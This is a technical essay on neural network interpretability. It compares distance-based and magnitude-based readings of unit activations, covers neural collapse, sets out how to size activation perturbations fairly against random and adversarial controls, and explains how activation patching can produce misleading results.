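The distance network has prototypes at 0 and 1 on a line, and its inputs lie between them. Two Abs units with pre-activations x and x − 1 measure the distances to the prototypes, and the nearer prototype wins. For x = 0.4, the distances are 0.4 and 0.6, so the prototype at 0 wins.

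| Change to both pre-activations | Logits of A and B in the magnitude network | Distances in the distance network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Scale to 1% | 0.03 and 0.02 | 0.004 and 0.006 |
| Scale to 1000% | 30 and 20 | 4 and 6 |
| Offset +10% of range | 4 and 4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Offset +20% of range | 5 and 6 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Positive scaling never changes either network's answer, but an offset above 10% of the range changes both. In the distance network, the offset has the same effect as moving the input towards the second prototype. In the magnitude network, it raises B's logit twice as fast as A's because B's readout weight is twice as large. Oursland's printed method probably also multiplies by 1 − p, in which case both networks change their answer at p = 1/11, about 9%.

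Clipping does distinguish this pair. If we cap the activations, B overtakes A when the cap falls below 2, whereas capping the distances can never make the larger one smaller than the other. But this difference also depends on the readout weights. If B's logit were h₂, no cap could make B win. And if a distance network doubled its first distance, distances of 0.25 and 0.6 would give scores of 0.5 and 0.6. Capping the distances at 0.4 would change the scores to 0.5 and 0.4 and reverse the decision.

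### Every linear readout has prototypes

The two readings overlap far beyond these examples. Suppose a network gives each class k a prototype cₖ in activation space and chooses the class whose prototype is nearest to h. The squared Euclidean distance is

‖h − cₖ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2cₖ·h + ‖cₖ‖².

The first term is the same for every class, so it cannot affect the choice. The nearest prototype is therefore the one with the largest value of

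2cₖ·h − ‖cₖ‖².

This is a linear readout with weights 2cₖ and biases −‖cₖ‖². *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which classifies inputs by the nearest prototype, gives the same derivation and notes that the shared term does not change the softmax probabilities either.

The argument also works in reverse. Take any linear readout with weights wₖ and biases bₖ, and set cₖ = wₖ/2. Then

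wₖ·h + bₖ = ‖h‖² − (‖h − cₖ‖² − νₖ), with νₖ = bₖ + ‖wₖ‖²/4.

The class with the largest logit is the one whose squared distance minus its constant νₖ is smallest. *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting regions as a power diagram. If bₖ = −‖wₖ‖²/4 for every class, the constants are all zero and the diagram becomes a Voronoi diagram, in which each region contains the points closer to its centre than to any other centre.

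In many networks, we can remove the constants. Adding the same vector to every class's weights moves the prototypes but changes all the logits by the same amount, so no decision changes. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are at least as many hidden units as classes, some choice of this vector makes all the constants equal, so we can drop them.

In the magnitude network above, for example, the prototypes (1.25, 0) for A and (0.75, 1) for B reproduce every decision. For h = (3, 1), the squared distances are 4.0625 and 5.0625, which differ by as much as the logits do. The points (0.25, −0.5) and (−0.25, 0.5) work just as well, although ReLU units can never produce their negative values. So a network built from feature detectors also chooses the nearest prototype, and this is true for infinitely many pairs of prototypes. The distance reading is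 informative about how a network works only if it specifies which points are the prototypes and connects them with the data.

*Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) extends the comparison to fully connected layers in general, showing that a layer of squared Euclidean distances has the same structure as a weighted sum plus a bias. The equivalence requires the same measure of distance for every class. If each class weights the directions differently, as in Oursland's OffsetL2 layer, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundaries between classes can curve.

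### Neural collapse and the class means

The average activations for each class are natural candidates for prototypes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied these averages in three types of image classifier on seven datasets, including MNIST. They kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, while the loss continued to fall towards zero. Four changes then took place in the activations just before the readout and in the readout itself:

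1. The activations for images of the same class drew together around the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the average of them all, approached equal lengths and equal, maximally wide angles. With ten classes, these angles are about 96 degrees.
3. Each class's readout weights lined up with its mean.
4. The network's decisions approached those of a rule that picks the nearest class mean.

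For the last of these, Papyan and colleagues compared the network's answer on each test image with the class whose mean over the training images was nearest. The share of images on which the two disagreed fell towards zero as training continued.

They also proved that the first two changes lead to the others if the readout is the best one for the collapsed activations, using either a squared-error loss or the largest-margin solution that cross-entropy training approaches. Let μₖ be the mean of class k and μ the mean of all the activations. After collapse, the logit of class k is, up to a constant shared by all classes,

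α(μₖ − μ)·(h − μ),

where α is a positive number. The squared distance from h to μₖ is

‖h − μₖ‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2(μₖ − μ)·(h − μ) + ‖μₖ − μ‖².

The first term is the same for every class. The last term is too, because the centred means have equal lengths. The class with the largest logit therefore also has the nearest mean.

This is stronger evidence for the distance reading than the algebra alone, because the data determine the prototypes. But the logit formula also describes a projection onto the direction μₖ − μ, and the class with the largest projection wins. The magnitude and direction readings therefore describe a fully collapsed readout just as well as the distance reading does. The result also applies to whole activation vectors, and single units need not measure the distance to anything.

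Not every network undergoes neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which looks for the effect in language models, lists noise-free labels and training beyond zero error among the conditions. For MNIST, Papyan and colleagues treat this phase of training as starting at 99.9% training accuracy. Oursland's Abs networks passed that threshold but his ReLU networks did not, so there is less reason to expect collapse in the ReLU networks.

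Later theory has made the conditions for collapse more specific. According to a review in *CÆNL* (2026), some deep models tend towards lower-dimensional solutions instead of full collapse, while certain regularised residual networks and transformers approach collapse more closely as they get deeper. For shallow ReLU networks, the kind closest to Oursland's, the review cites work by Hong and Ling in which collapse depends on the architecture and on the signal and noise in the data. *CÆNL* also warns that tight clusters alone do not show that a network agrees with the nearest-mean rule. Showing this requires comparing the network's decisions with the rule's, as Papyan and colleagues did.

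### Whether the choice of reading still matters

Oursland accepts much of this equivalence. In his first paper, he wrote that negation converts distance metrics into intensity metrics and back, and by July 2026 he was calling the computation "unchanged in either reading".

Two equivalent descriptions can still differ in usefulness. Oursland says he found his later training objective by treating a network's outputs as distances and asking which loss function would suit them. *MahaVar* (2026) bases a method for detecting out-of-distribution inputs on Mahalanobis distances and neural collapse. Activation maximisation comes from the magnitude reading, in which a high value indicates a good match. These successes are reasons to keep both descriptions, but they don't show which one is true of a given network, because a method suggested by one description would work equally well in an equivalent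 network described the other way.

Oursland's account is also more specific than the general claim that networks measure distances. Oursland predicts where a unit's boundary should lie relative to clusters in the data, and a network could turn out not to fit that prediction.

### Predictions that could differ

The distance and magnitude readings may predict different results for inputs far from the training data. If closeness to a prototype counts as evidence for a class, the evidence for every class should fall as an input moves away from all the prototypes, as it did in Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF networks. Softmax probabilities are a poor test of this, because a nearest-prototype rule based on squared distances gives exactly the same probabilities as a linear readout, however far away the input is. The logits are more informative, since they must all eventually fall in every direction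 if they are negative distances from points, whereas some should keep rising in at least some directions if they measure feature strength. A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because cross-entropy is unaffected by any amount added equally to all the logits and so does not control their overall level.

The two readings also predict different response shapes. On the distance reading, the evidence for a class should peak when a unit's pre-activation reaches a particular value and fall on either side, while on the magnitude reading it should rise steadily. An experimenter could test this by varying one pre-activation over its normal range, holding the others fixed and recording each logit. For an Abs unit, the readout weights already show the shape, because a negative weight produces a peak at zero and a positive weight produces a valley. The experimenter would then check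 whether the classes whose images lie near a unit's boundary tend to have negative weights from that unit. A single ReLU unit can't produce a peak, so for ReLU networks the experimenter would have to look at combinations of units, for instance by moving an input through a cluster and out the other side.

Checking where the boundaries lie is the most direct test of Oursland's theory. An Abs unit's boundary should pass through the mean of a cluster. The prediction for ReLU is less clear because Oursland has given two accounts. In his first paper, he puts the boundary just outside the cluster, with the cluster on the active side, so its members' activations range from zero to twice the cluster's half-width. In the perturbation paper, the cluster lies on the inactive side. Anyone testing the theory would have to choose between these accounts beforehand.

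It would also need a measure of how often boundaries pass near class means by chance. If the ten class means of MNIST were scattered along a unit's pre-activation like independent draws from a normal distribution centred on the boundary, at least one would lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the boundary in about 56% of units, even if training did nothing to place boundaries there. The theory becomes harder to refute if boundaries near the wrong classes also count, as they do in Oursland's account of output units that give the correct class a large value. One possible control is to shuffle the biases among units with similar ranges and see whether the real boundaries lie closer to class means than the shuffled ones. However, class means only approximate the clusters in Oursland's theory, because a digit can have several written forms, each with its own cluster.

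Researchers could also calibrate the perturbation test by running it on networks whose design they know. Oursland has suggested a way to build the distance networks, although he proposed it as a starting point for training. His method finds clusters in the training images, computes the principal directions of each cluster, and sets the hidden weights and biases from the Mahalanobis formulas. If researchers kept these values fixed and trained only the readout, the hidden units would measure distances from known means. For comparison, they could build networks whose hidden units respond more strongly the better an input matches a fixed pattern, and train only the readout there too.

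If scaling, clipping and offsets affected the two groups in the same way, the pattern Oursland found would not be evidence for either reading. If the groups differed reliably, including in pairs with similar accuracy and margins, an experimenter could compare an ordinary trained network with both. No published study appears to have done this calibration. Oursland's follow-up on forced representations comes closest, but he did not perturb those networks. He also fixed only the form of their outputs, so perturbing them would calibrate only part of the method.

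## Making perturbations comparable in size and direction

Oursland expressed offsets as a percentage of a unit's range and scalings as a factor. These scales differ, so we can't tell from them whether an offset of 10% is a smaller change than scaling to 10%. To compare the two, we need to measure how far each moves the activation vector.

### How far an offset and a scaling move one vector

Suppose a layer has four units with activations h = (4, 2, 2, 1), a vector of length 5, and every unit ranges from 0 to 10. Multiplying h by s moves it a distance of 5|s − 1| along its own direction. An offset of 10% of the range adds the fixed vector (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2, and also changes the direction of h.

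| Change | New activations | Distance moved | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale to 10% | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 4.5 | 0° |
| Scale to 1000% | (40, 20, 20, 10) | 45 | 0° |
| Offset +10% | (5, 3, 3, 2) | 2 | 7° |
| Offset −10% | (3, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 15° |

For this vector, scaling to 1000% is more than 20 times as large a change as the 10% offset. A scaling of the same size as the offset would use a factor of 0.6 or 1.4. Oursland's networks therefore seem to tolerate large scalings better than small offsets. But the two changes also differ in direction. Scaling moves a vector along its own direction, which barely affects the order of the logits, whatever the activations mean.

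The sizes also vary between inputs. If another input produces activations a quarter as large, (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25), scaling to 1000% moves them by only 11.25. The 10% offset still moves them by 2 but turns the vector by 16° instead of 7°.

The size of a perturbation also depends on where we measure it and which norm we use. Oursland changed pre-activations, and the activations may move less, because a ReLU unit with a pre-activation of −3 outputs zero both before and after an offset of 1. Scaling h by 1.4 adds (1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4), which has the same Euclidean length as the offset but a larger max norm, 1.6 instead of 1.

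### Random noise as a control

Comparing adversarial changes with random noise tests whether size alone explains the damage. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST images and still measured 51% accuracy, although the images were hardly readable. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the adversarial size, made their networks with two hidden layers misclassify about 5% of the training images.

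Goodfellow and colleagues explained why noise is so inefficient. If the entries of a random change η average zero and are uncorrelated, the expected value of w·η is zero for any weights w, because some entries raise the score and others lower it. If the noise adds or subtracts ε at random for each of n inputs, and every weight has size m, a single draw typically shifts the score by εm√n, while the adversarial change with the same max norm shifts it by εmn. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the adversarial shift is 28 times as large.

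This also gives a rough check on the 51% figure. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a length of about 28, but its typical component along any one direction is only 1. An adversarial change of size 0.06 has a length of about 1.7. If the boundary with one other class were flat and 1.7 away, the noise would cross it about 5% of the time. Each image has nine wrong classes, and some images are closer to a boundary than average, so an error rate of 49% is not surprising.

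Noise is also a poor substitute for attacks in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on images with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on images with each pixel's change drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25. Under the fast gradient sign method, the two networks' error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

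### Why both results can hold at once

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, gave a mathematical account of this contrast. Suppose that an input lies at distance a from a flat boundary, and that we draw a random change from a ball of radius r, where r is at least a. The probability that the change crosses the boundary is at most

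½(1 − a²/r²)^(n/2).

With 784 dimensions and r = 2a, this is less than 1 in 10⁴⁹. With r = 10a, it is about 1%.

Sutton and colleagues extended the argument to whole datasets. In their simplest model, the inputs of each class lie in a ball of radius 1, and a flat boundary runs halfway between the two centres. If the centres are 0.1 apart in 10,000 dimensions and the inputs spread evenly through each ball, the balls overlap almost completely, yet the theorems guarantee that the classifier mislabels at most 2 inputs in a million. An attack of length 0.1 can fool it on all but about 2 inputs in a million, while a random change drawn from a ball of radius 0.5 causes an error at most 0.4% of the time. This happens because, in many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre. Nearly every input is therefore about 0.05 from the boundary, and a random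 change has only a small component towards it.

The result depends on this gap between the inputs and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which the typical gap shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, and random changes continue to cause errors in that case. They also warn that the result does not carry over directly to changes with a fixed max norm, because the Euclidean length of such changes grows with the number of pixels.

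To test the contrast on real images, they searched for a small successful attack on each image and then tried 2,000 random changes from balls with radii 2, 5 and 10 times the attack's length. The last three columns show the share of successfully attacked test images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error.

| Test images | Attack succeeded (%) | Noise up to 2 times (%) | Up to 5 times (%) | Up to 10 times (%) |
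|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96 | 0.17 | 2.57 | 40.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01 | 0.09 | 13.35 | 57.43 |
| German traffic signs | 77.00 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.07 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2 | not tested | not tested | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07 | not tested | not tested | 1.4 |

The first three rows are medians over binary classifiers. The error rates would be even lower with only one random change per image.

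The CIFAR-10 result for the largest changes is much higher than the theorem for a flat boundary allows. With 3,072 dimensions and r = 10a, at most one draw in 10 million should succeed. The boundaries may curve, or the attacks may have missed smaller perturbations that cross them. If the true distance to the boundary were half the length of the perturbation the attack found, about 0.3% of draws would succeed, and 2,000 draws would almost certainly include a success.

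Adding random noise measures the effect of a typical direction, while an adversarial attack estimates the effect of the worst one. A hand-designed offset may not resemble either, so its effect is easier to interpret when compared with both.

### Activations have no fixed scale

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, but a hidden unit has no fixed range. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing what the network computes. Adding the same constant to the unit's pre-activation then has a tenth of the effect it had before.

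A network can reduce the effect of fixed-size perturbations to its hidden units by increasing their activations, so Goodfellow and colleagues tried rotating the hidden vector instead. Rotating a vector h by an angle θ moves it by 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2), so the displacement grows in proportion to the size of the vector. They succeeded in training maxout networks this way, but the rotations improved performance on ordinary images much less than perturbing the input did.

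We should therefore at least measure a displacement relative to the length of the vector, which matters a great deal when comparing language models. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) gives typical lengths of 15 to 25 for hidden states in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small research model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an average length of about 1,640 for Qwen3-1.7B. A displacement of 5 is 20% to 33% of the length in the first model but about 0.3% in the second.

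Relative length can also mislead if a few activations dominate. In the earlier example of a massive activation, with one entry of 2,000 and 4,095 entries of 0.2, the small entries have a combined length of 12.8. A perturbation 1% as long as the whole vector has a length of 20, more than all the small entries together. Comparing the perturbation's length with the typical distance between the hidden states of two ordinary inputs gives a useful second measure of its size.

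Rounding can also change a perturbation's size. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a study of small changes to a model's weights and optimiser during training, scales each random change to the norm of the quantity it alters, then measures the change's size again after rounding.

### Rotation and scaling over equal distances

Vardhan and Teja used the same idea to compare direction with magnitude. To move a hidden state h by a distance δ, they either multiply it by

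1 ± δ/‖h‖

or rotate it in a random direction by the angle

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)).

For the four-unit vector above, a distance of 2 requires a rotation of 23°.

They changed the hidden states of all tokens in layers 8 to 15 of the 24 layers in Pythia-410M. They measured the model's loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and tested its grammar on 200 pairs of sentences, counting a pair as correct when the model gave a higher probability to the sentence whose verb agrees with its subject. Without perturbation, the loss was 4.107 and accuracy was 89.5%.

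| Distance | Loss increase, scaling | Loss increase, rotation | Grammar accuracy, scaling (%) | Grammar accuracy, rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not given | not given |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | not given | not given |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1 | 87.9 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0 | 77.1 |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5 | 67.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | not given | not given |

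Rotation raises the loss far more than scaling does, especially over short distances, but scaling damages grammar more. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and magnitude have partly separate roles.

The results for long distances are hard to interpret. Rotation by a distance of 10 already raises the loss to 11.2, which is higher than the loss of about 10.8 for a model that gave each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability. At a distance of 20, scaling down would also reverse the direction of any hidden state shorter than 20.

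The distances match only where each edit is made. With a distance of 5, hidden states in the final layer ended up 123.8 from their original positions after rotation and 38.9 after scaling. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this gap contributes to the difference in loss, but also take it as evidence that the network treats the two kinds of change differently.

They link the grammar result to a weak correlation between a hidden state's length and its word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. Scaling reduced this correlation from 0.142 to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126. But we would expect this difference whether or not the model uses length to process grammar, because scaling randomly changes each vector's length and rotation preserves it by design.

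The pattern held in two other models but reversed in a third. In Pythia-1.4B, rotation raised the loss 56.8 times as much as scaling at a distance of 2, compared with 23.2 times in the smaller model. Some of this increase could come from longer hidden states, since the ratio is higher when the displacement is small relative to the hidden state's length. In OPT-1.3B, the ratio was 32.7. In TinyLlama-1.1B, scaling did about five times as much damage as rotation over short distances.

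Vardhan and Teja suspect that TinyLlama is more sensitive to scaling because its normalisation divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. But both types of normalisation remove a common scaling factor, so this difference doesn't obviously explain the result. The models also differ in other ways.

### Which random directions to compare with

Vardhan and Teja caution that perturbations of equal Euclidean size may not be comparable, because a network can be much more sensitive in some directions than in others. Hidden states also vary much more along some directions, so a direction chosen uniformly at random may be a poor control for one that ordinary inputs produce.

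Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed how much the choice matters. They moved hidden states at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and measured the change in the probabilities of the next token, averaged over about 2 million tokens. They compared five kinds of direction:

1. a direction drawn evenly from all possibilities;
2. from the original hidden state towards another real one;
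3. from the original towards an artificial state, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones;
4. the difference between two other real states;
5. the difference between two artificial states.

Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier compared the second kind with the third. GPT-2's output changed at a smaller distance when the perturbation moved toward a real state, which seemed to show that the model was especially sensitive to directions made of real features.

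Lee and Heimersheim pointed out that both kinds of direction subtract the original state. Moving from x towards y adds some of y but also removes some of x. If x and y are perpendicular and equally long, the direction from x to y has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with x. The fourth and fifth kinds avoid this problem. Perturbations in these directions had less effect than those in the second and third, and the difference between real and artificial states almost disappeared. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the subtraction probably explains the earlier result.

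The baseline also changed a conclusion about sparse autoencoders. Gurnee had found that replacing a hidden state with an autoencoder's reconstruction altered GPT-2's predictions much more than a change of the same length in a uniformly random direction, so the reconstruction errors looked pathological. At layer 6, however, the errors had about the same effect as differences between other hidden states, though the match varied between layers.

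Each autoencoder feature had more effect than evenly drawn directions, but not all had more effect than differences between artificial states. These conclusions rest mainly on averages, and Lee and Heimersheim found the pattern less clear in individual cases.

### Sudden changes along a path

The effect of a perturbation may not grow steadily with its size. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. For each pair, they moved the last token's hidden state after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's state to the other's, using 50 points per line. They did this in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

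The output typically changed little at first, then changed sharply over a short stretch, then levelled off. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In untrained models, the output changed almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

These jumps make comparisons at a single distance unreliable. If one direction reaches its jump at a distance of 9 and another at 11, a test at 10 will suggest a large difference in sensitivity. Varying the distance and recording where each jump occurs is safer.

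Moving along a straight line between two states can also change the vector's length. The midpoint between two perpendicular states of equal length is 29% shorter than either. Janiak and colleagues expect the length to stay nearly constant along most lines because the space has many dimensions, but this holds only if the two states already point in similar directions.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated hidden states to keep their length constant. For pairs of directions, they measured how far they had to rotate a state towards each direction, or towards a mixture of the two, before the response in a late layer crossed a threshold. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70, so they set a separate threshold for each pair.

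They model the response as depending on

w₁|a₁|ᵖ + w₂|a₂|ᵖ,

where a₁ and a₂ are the components of the change along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p = 2, an equal mixture of two directions to which the model is equally sensitive crosses the threshold at the same distance as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to go further. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B.

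| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between prompts that vary in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions found by searching for a large response | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired inputs | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal directions of the hidden states | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
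| Evenly drawn random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

Differences between randomly paired inputs are an especially good control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average about 30 differences between hidden states, as they do for a concept such as gender, but these pairs have no concept in common. They found the same result for concepts in five other models and when they added the directions instead of rotating towards them. The effect is modest, since at their median of p = 2.3 the mixture has to go only about 5% further.

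Even a control with realistic statistics may differ from a real hidden state. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real hidden states with three artificial kinds in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. One kind matched only the distribution of lengths, another was made by shuffling each entry between real states, and the third matched the mean and covariance. They moved each state around a circle centred on the origin, which kept its length constant, and measured how much the next layers lengthened it. Straight lines had worked poorly because the states at their far ends were so long that the layers did little more than add a constant.

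Real states lay in a region of modest growth, usually at a small peak within it. States that matched only in length fell outside this region, and the other two kinds fell inside it but not at such a peak. At the best layers, a threshold on growth scored 0.965 to 0.997 at separating real states from those with matching mean and covariance, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial states built from autoencoder features lack the flat regions that surround real ones. A control can therefore match in size and still put the network into an off-distribution state.

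One remedy is to use a real state as the replacement. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces the hidden state at the second mention of a name with either the state from a matched prompt that has a different name or a random vector of the same length. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of disrupting the state from the effect of the new name.

### Measuring size in a network's features

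Another option is to measure the size of an image perturbation by its effect on hidden layers. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ‖x′ − x‖² + λ′ Σ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖².

Here M is the original class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, T is a negative target for that lead, and Cₗ gives the responses of layer l. The sum over a chosen set of layers penalises small pixel changes that grow as they pass through the network. Without it, this is an ordinary attack that penalises only changes in the pixels.

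The resulting changes tended to concentrate on the object rather than the background. Elliott and colleagues tested whether a map of the changes pointed to the right object. The success rate rose from 83.4% without the extra term to 85.1% with the best choice of layers, and from 87.1% to 90.8% on resized images.

This measure adds up raw differences, so layers with large activations count more, and a value from one network means little in another. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that adversarial examples undermine the idea that distance between a network's features matches what people see, because two images can look the same but have very different features. Using a hidden layer to define the size of a change is also partly circular if the aim is to find out what that layer represents.

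### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Choose a layer, and decide whether to measure before or after the nonlinear function. For each input, record the distance moved after rounding. Report it relative to the length of the vector and to the typical distance between two ordinary inputs.

2. Match the perturbations for each input separately. For a distance δ, scale the vector by 1 ± δ/‖h‖, stretch or shrink the offset pattern to length δ, and choose the rotation angle from Vardhan and Teja's formula. Keep δ below ‖h‖ so that scaling cannot reverse the vector.

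3. Apply random changes of the same length as controls. Include evenly drawn directions and differences between the activations of two other inputs.

4. Search for the most harmful change of that length, to see how close each designed perturbation comes to the worst case.

5. Increase δ in small steps until the predictions fail. Record the margin at each step and the distance at which the predicted class changes.

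6. Repeat the comparison with another norm, and measure how far the perturbations have spread by the final layer. If the order of the perturbations depends on the measure, report both results.

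## What sensitivity can show about mechanism

Matching perturbations in size makes it fair to compare how strongly a network reacts to them, but it doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers. Changing a property may make those answers worse even if the network doesn't normally use that property, and may leave them no worse even if it does.

### Untrained networks are sensitive too

Small perturbations can fool untrained networks as well as trained ones, so sensitivity alone is not a sign of learning. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that untrained networks have adversarial examples. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, no biases and a single output f(x), whose sign gives the class. The weights are drawn independently from normal distributions.

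Take any input x except zero. If no layer is too narrow compared with the widest, then with probability at least 1 − δ a step along the gradient of f reverses the sign of f, and the length of this step is at most

c‖x‖√(log(1/δ)/d),

where d is the number of inputs and c depends only on the number of layers.

A single weighted sum shows where the √d comes from. If f(x) = w·x, the nearest point where f is zero is ‖x‖ |cos θ| from x, where θ is the angle between w and x. In many dimensions, a random w is nearly perpendicular to any given input, and |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d. The distance is therefore about 3.6% of the input's length for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and 0.26% for the 150,528 values of a colour photograph.

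Bartlett and colleagues show that in wide random ReLU networks the gradient barely changes over a fairly large region around x, so the network is almost linear there. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, at least for untrained networks, but Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. They also prove that if the number of layers grows as a power of d, the output becomes nearly constant and adversarial examples disappear.

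The theorem suggests a control for perturbation tests, which is to repeat them on untrained networks with the same architecture. An untrained network's accuracy is already near chance, so the experimenter would instead record how often each perturbation changes its answer. If perturbations of the same relative size change the answers of trained and untrained networks equally often, those changes are not evidence that the trained network has learned to use anything.

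Comparing trained networks with untrained ones has already exposed problems with other methods. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by Adebayo and co-workers that some popular methods for highlighting important pixels are insensitive to whether the network has been trained. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), Heap and co-workers found that sparse autoencoders get similar interpretability scores on random and trained language models.

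Figures for MNIST allow a rough comparison between trained networks and a random weighted sum. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues used against their small networks had a length of about 1.6, or about 17% of the length of a typical digit image. For a random weighted sum, 3.6% is enough. Training therefore seems to have made these networks less sensitive, although the two cases differ in their number of classes and in the limits on pixel values. Either way, the existence of small adversarial perturbations is little evidence of what a network has learned.

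Transfer between networks is better evidence. Two independent random functions have almost perpendicular gradients, so an attack on one barely affects the other. For random weighted sums of 784 pixels, an attack just large enough to reach one sum's boundary typically shifts another sum by only 3.6% of that other sum's usual size. But Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged attacks often fooled networks trained on different images. Near-linearity alone can't explain this, so the networks must have had something in common, most likely something they had learned.

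### Activating an unused pathway

Another problem is that editing a network's hidden activations may produce an effect that never occurs in normal operation. A common edit is activation patching. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and copies the activations of one component into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers Paris instead of Rome, the component seems important for recalling where landmarks are.

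A feature may occupy only one direction in the component's activations, so researchers also patch single directions. Let A be the text they copy from and B the text they copy into. For a direction v of length 1, the new activations are

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

This gives B the same value as A along v and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use v. This happens when v combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The disconnected direction has different values for A and B but doesn't affect later computation. The dormant direction can change the answer but has the same value for both texts. Patching either direction alone doesn't change the answer.

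In an invented example, a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the model computes the score r + h₂, where r bypasses the layer. The model answers Paris if the score is positive and Rome if it is negative. For text A, h = (6, 0) and r = 2. For text B, h = (0, 0) and r = −2. The first unit is disconnected because it doesn't affect the score. The second is dormant because it can affect the score but is 0 for both texts.

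| What we copy from A into B | New activations for B | New score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | −2 |
| First unit | (6, 0) | −2 |
| Second unit | (0, 0) | −2 |
| Whole layer | (6, 0) | −2 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | (3, 3) | 1 |

Only the last patch makes the model answer Paris. It converts half of the difference in the unit that the model ignores into activity in the other unit. If h₂ is zero for all ordinary texts, the patched activation is off-distribution. Someone who saw only the new answer would conclude that the layer stores locations along the patched direction, even though that direction plays no part in the model's normal answer.

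Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a real language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction that changes the answer when patched. The search found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task according to an earlier analysis. This kind of search makes the problem more likely because its objective rewards any direction that changes the answer.

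Makelov and colleagues also link the illusion to fact editing. One way to change a fact in a language model is to add a rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row of numbers, to one layer's weights. They show that for a patch along a single direction, there is a rank-one edit with approximately the same effect. Such an edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, which could explain why edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and co-workers observed.

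The patching result could also mean that the layer does contain the information, in two directions whose effects normally cancel. In the example, the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) contribute 3 and −3 to the score for A, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this as an equivalent description. But their results suggest that such a pair would exist in every layer of this type between two components that exchange a feature, and they find it implausible that models store so many hidden copies.

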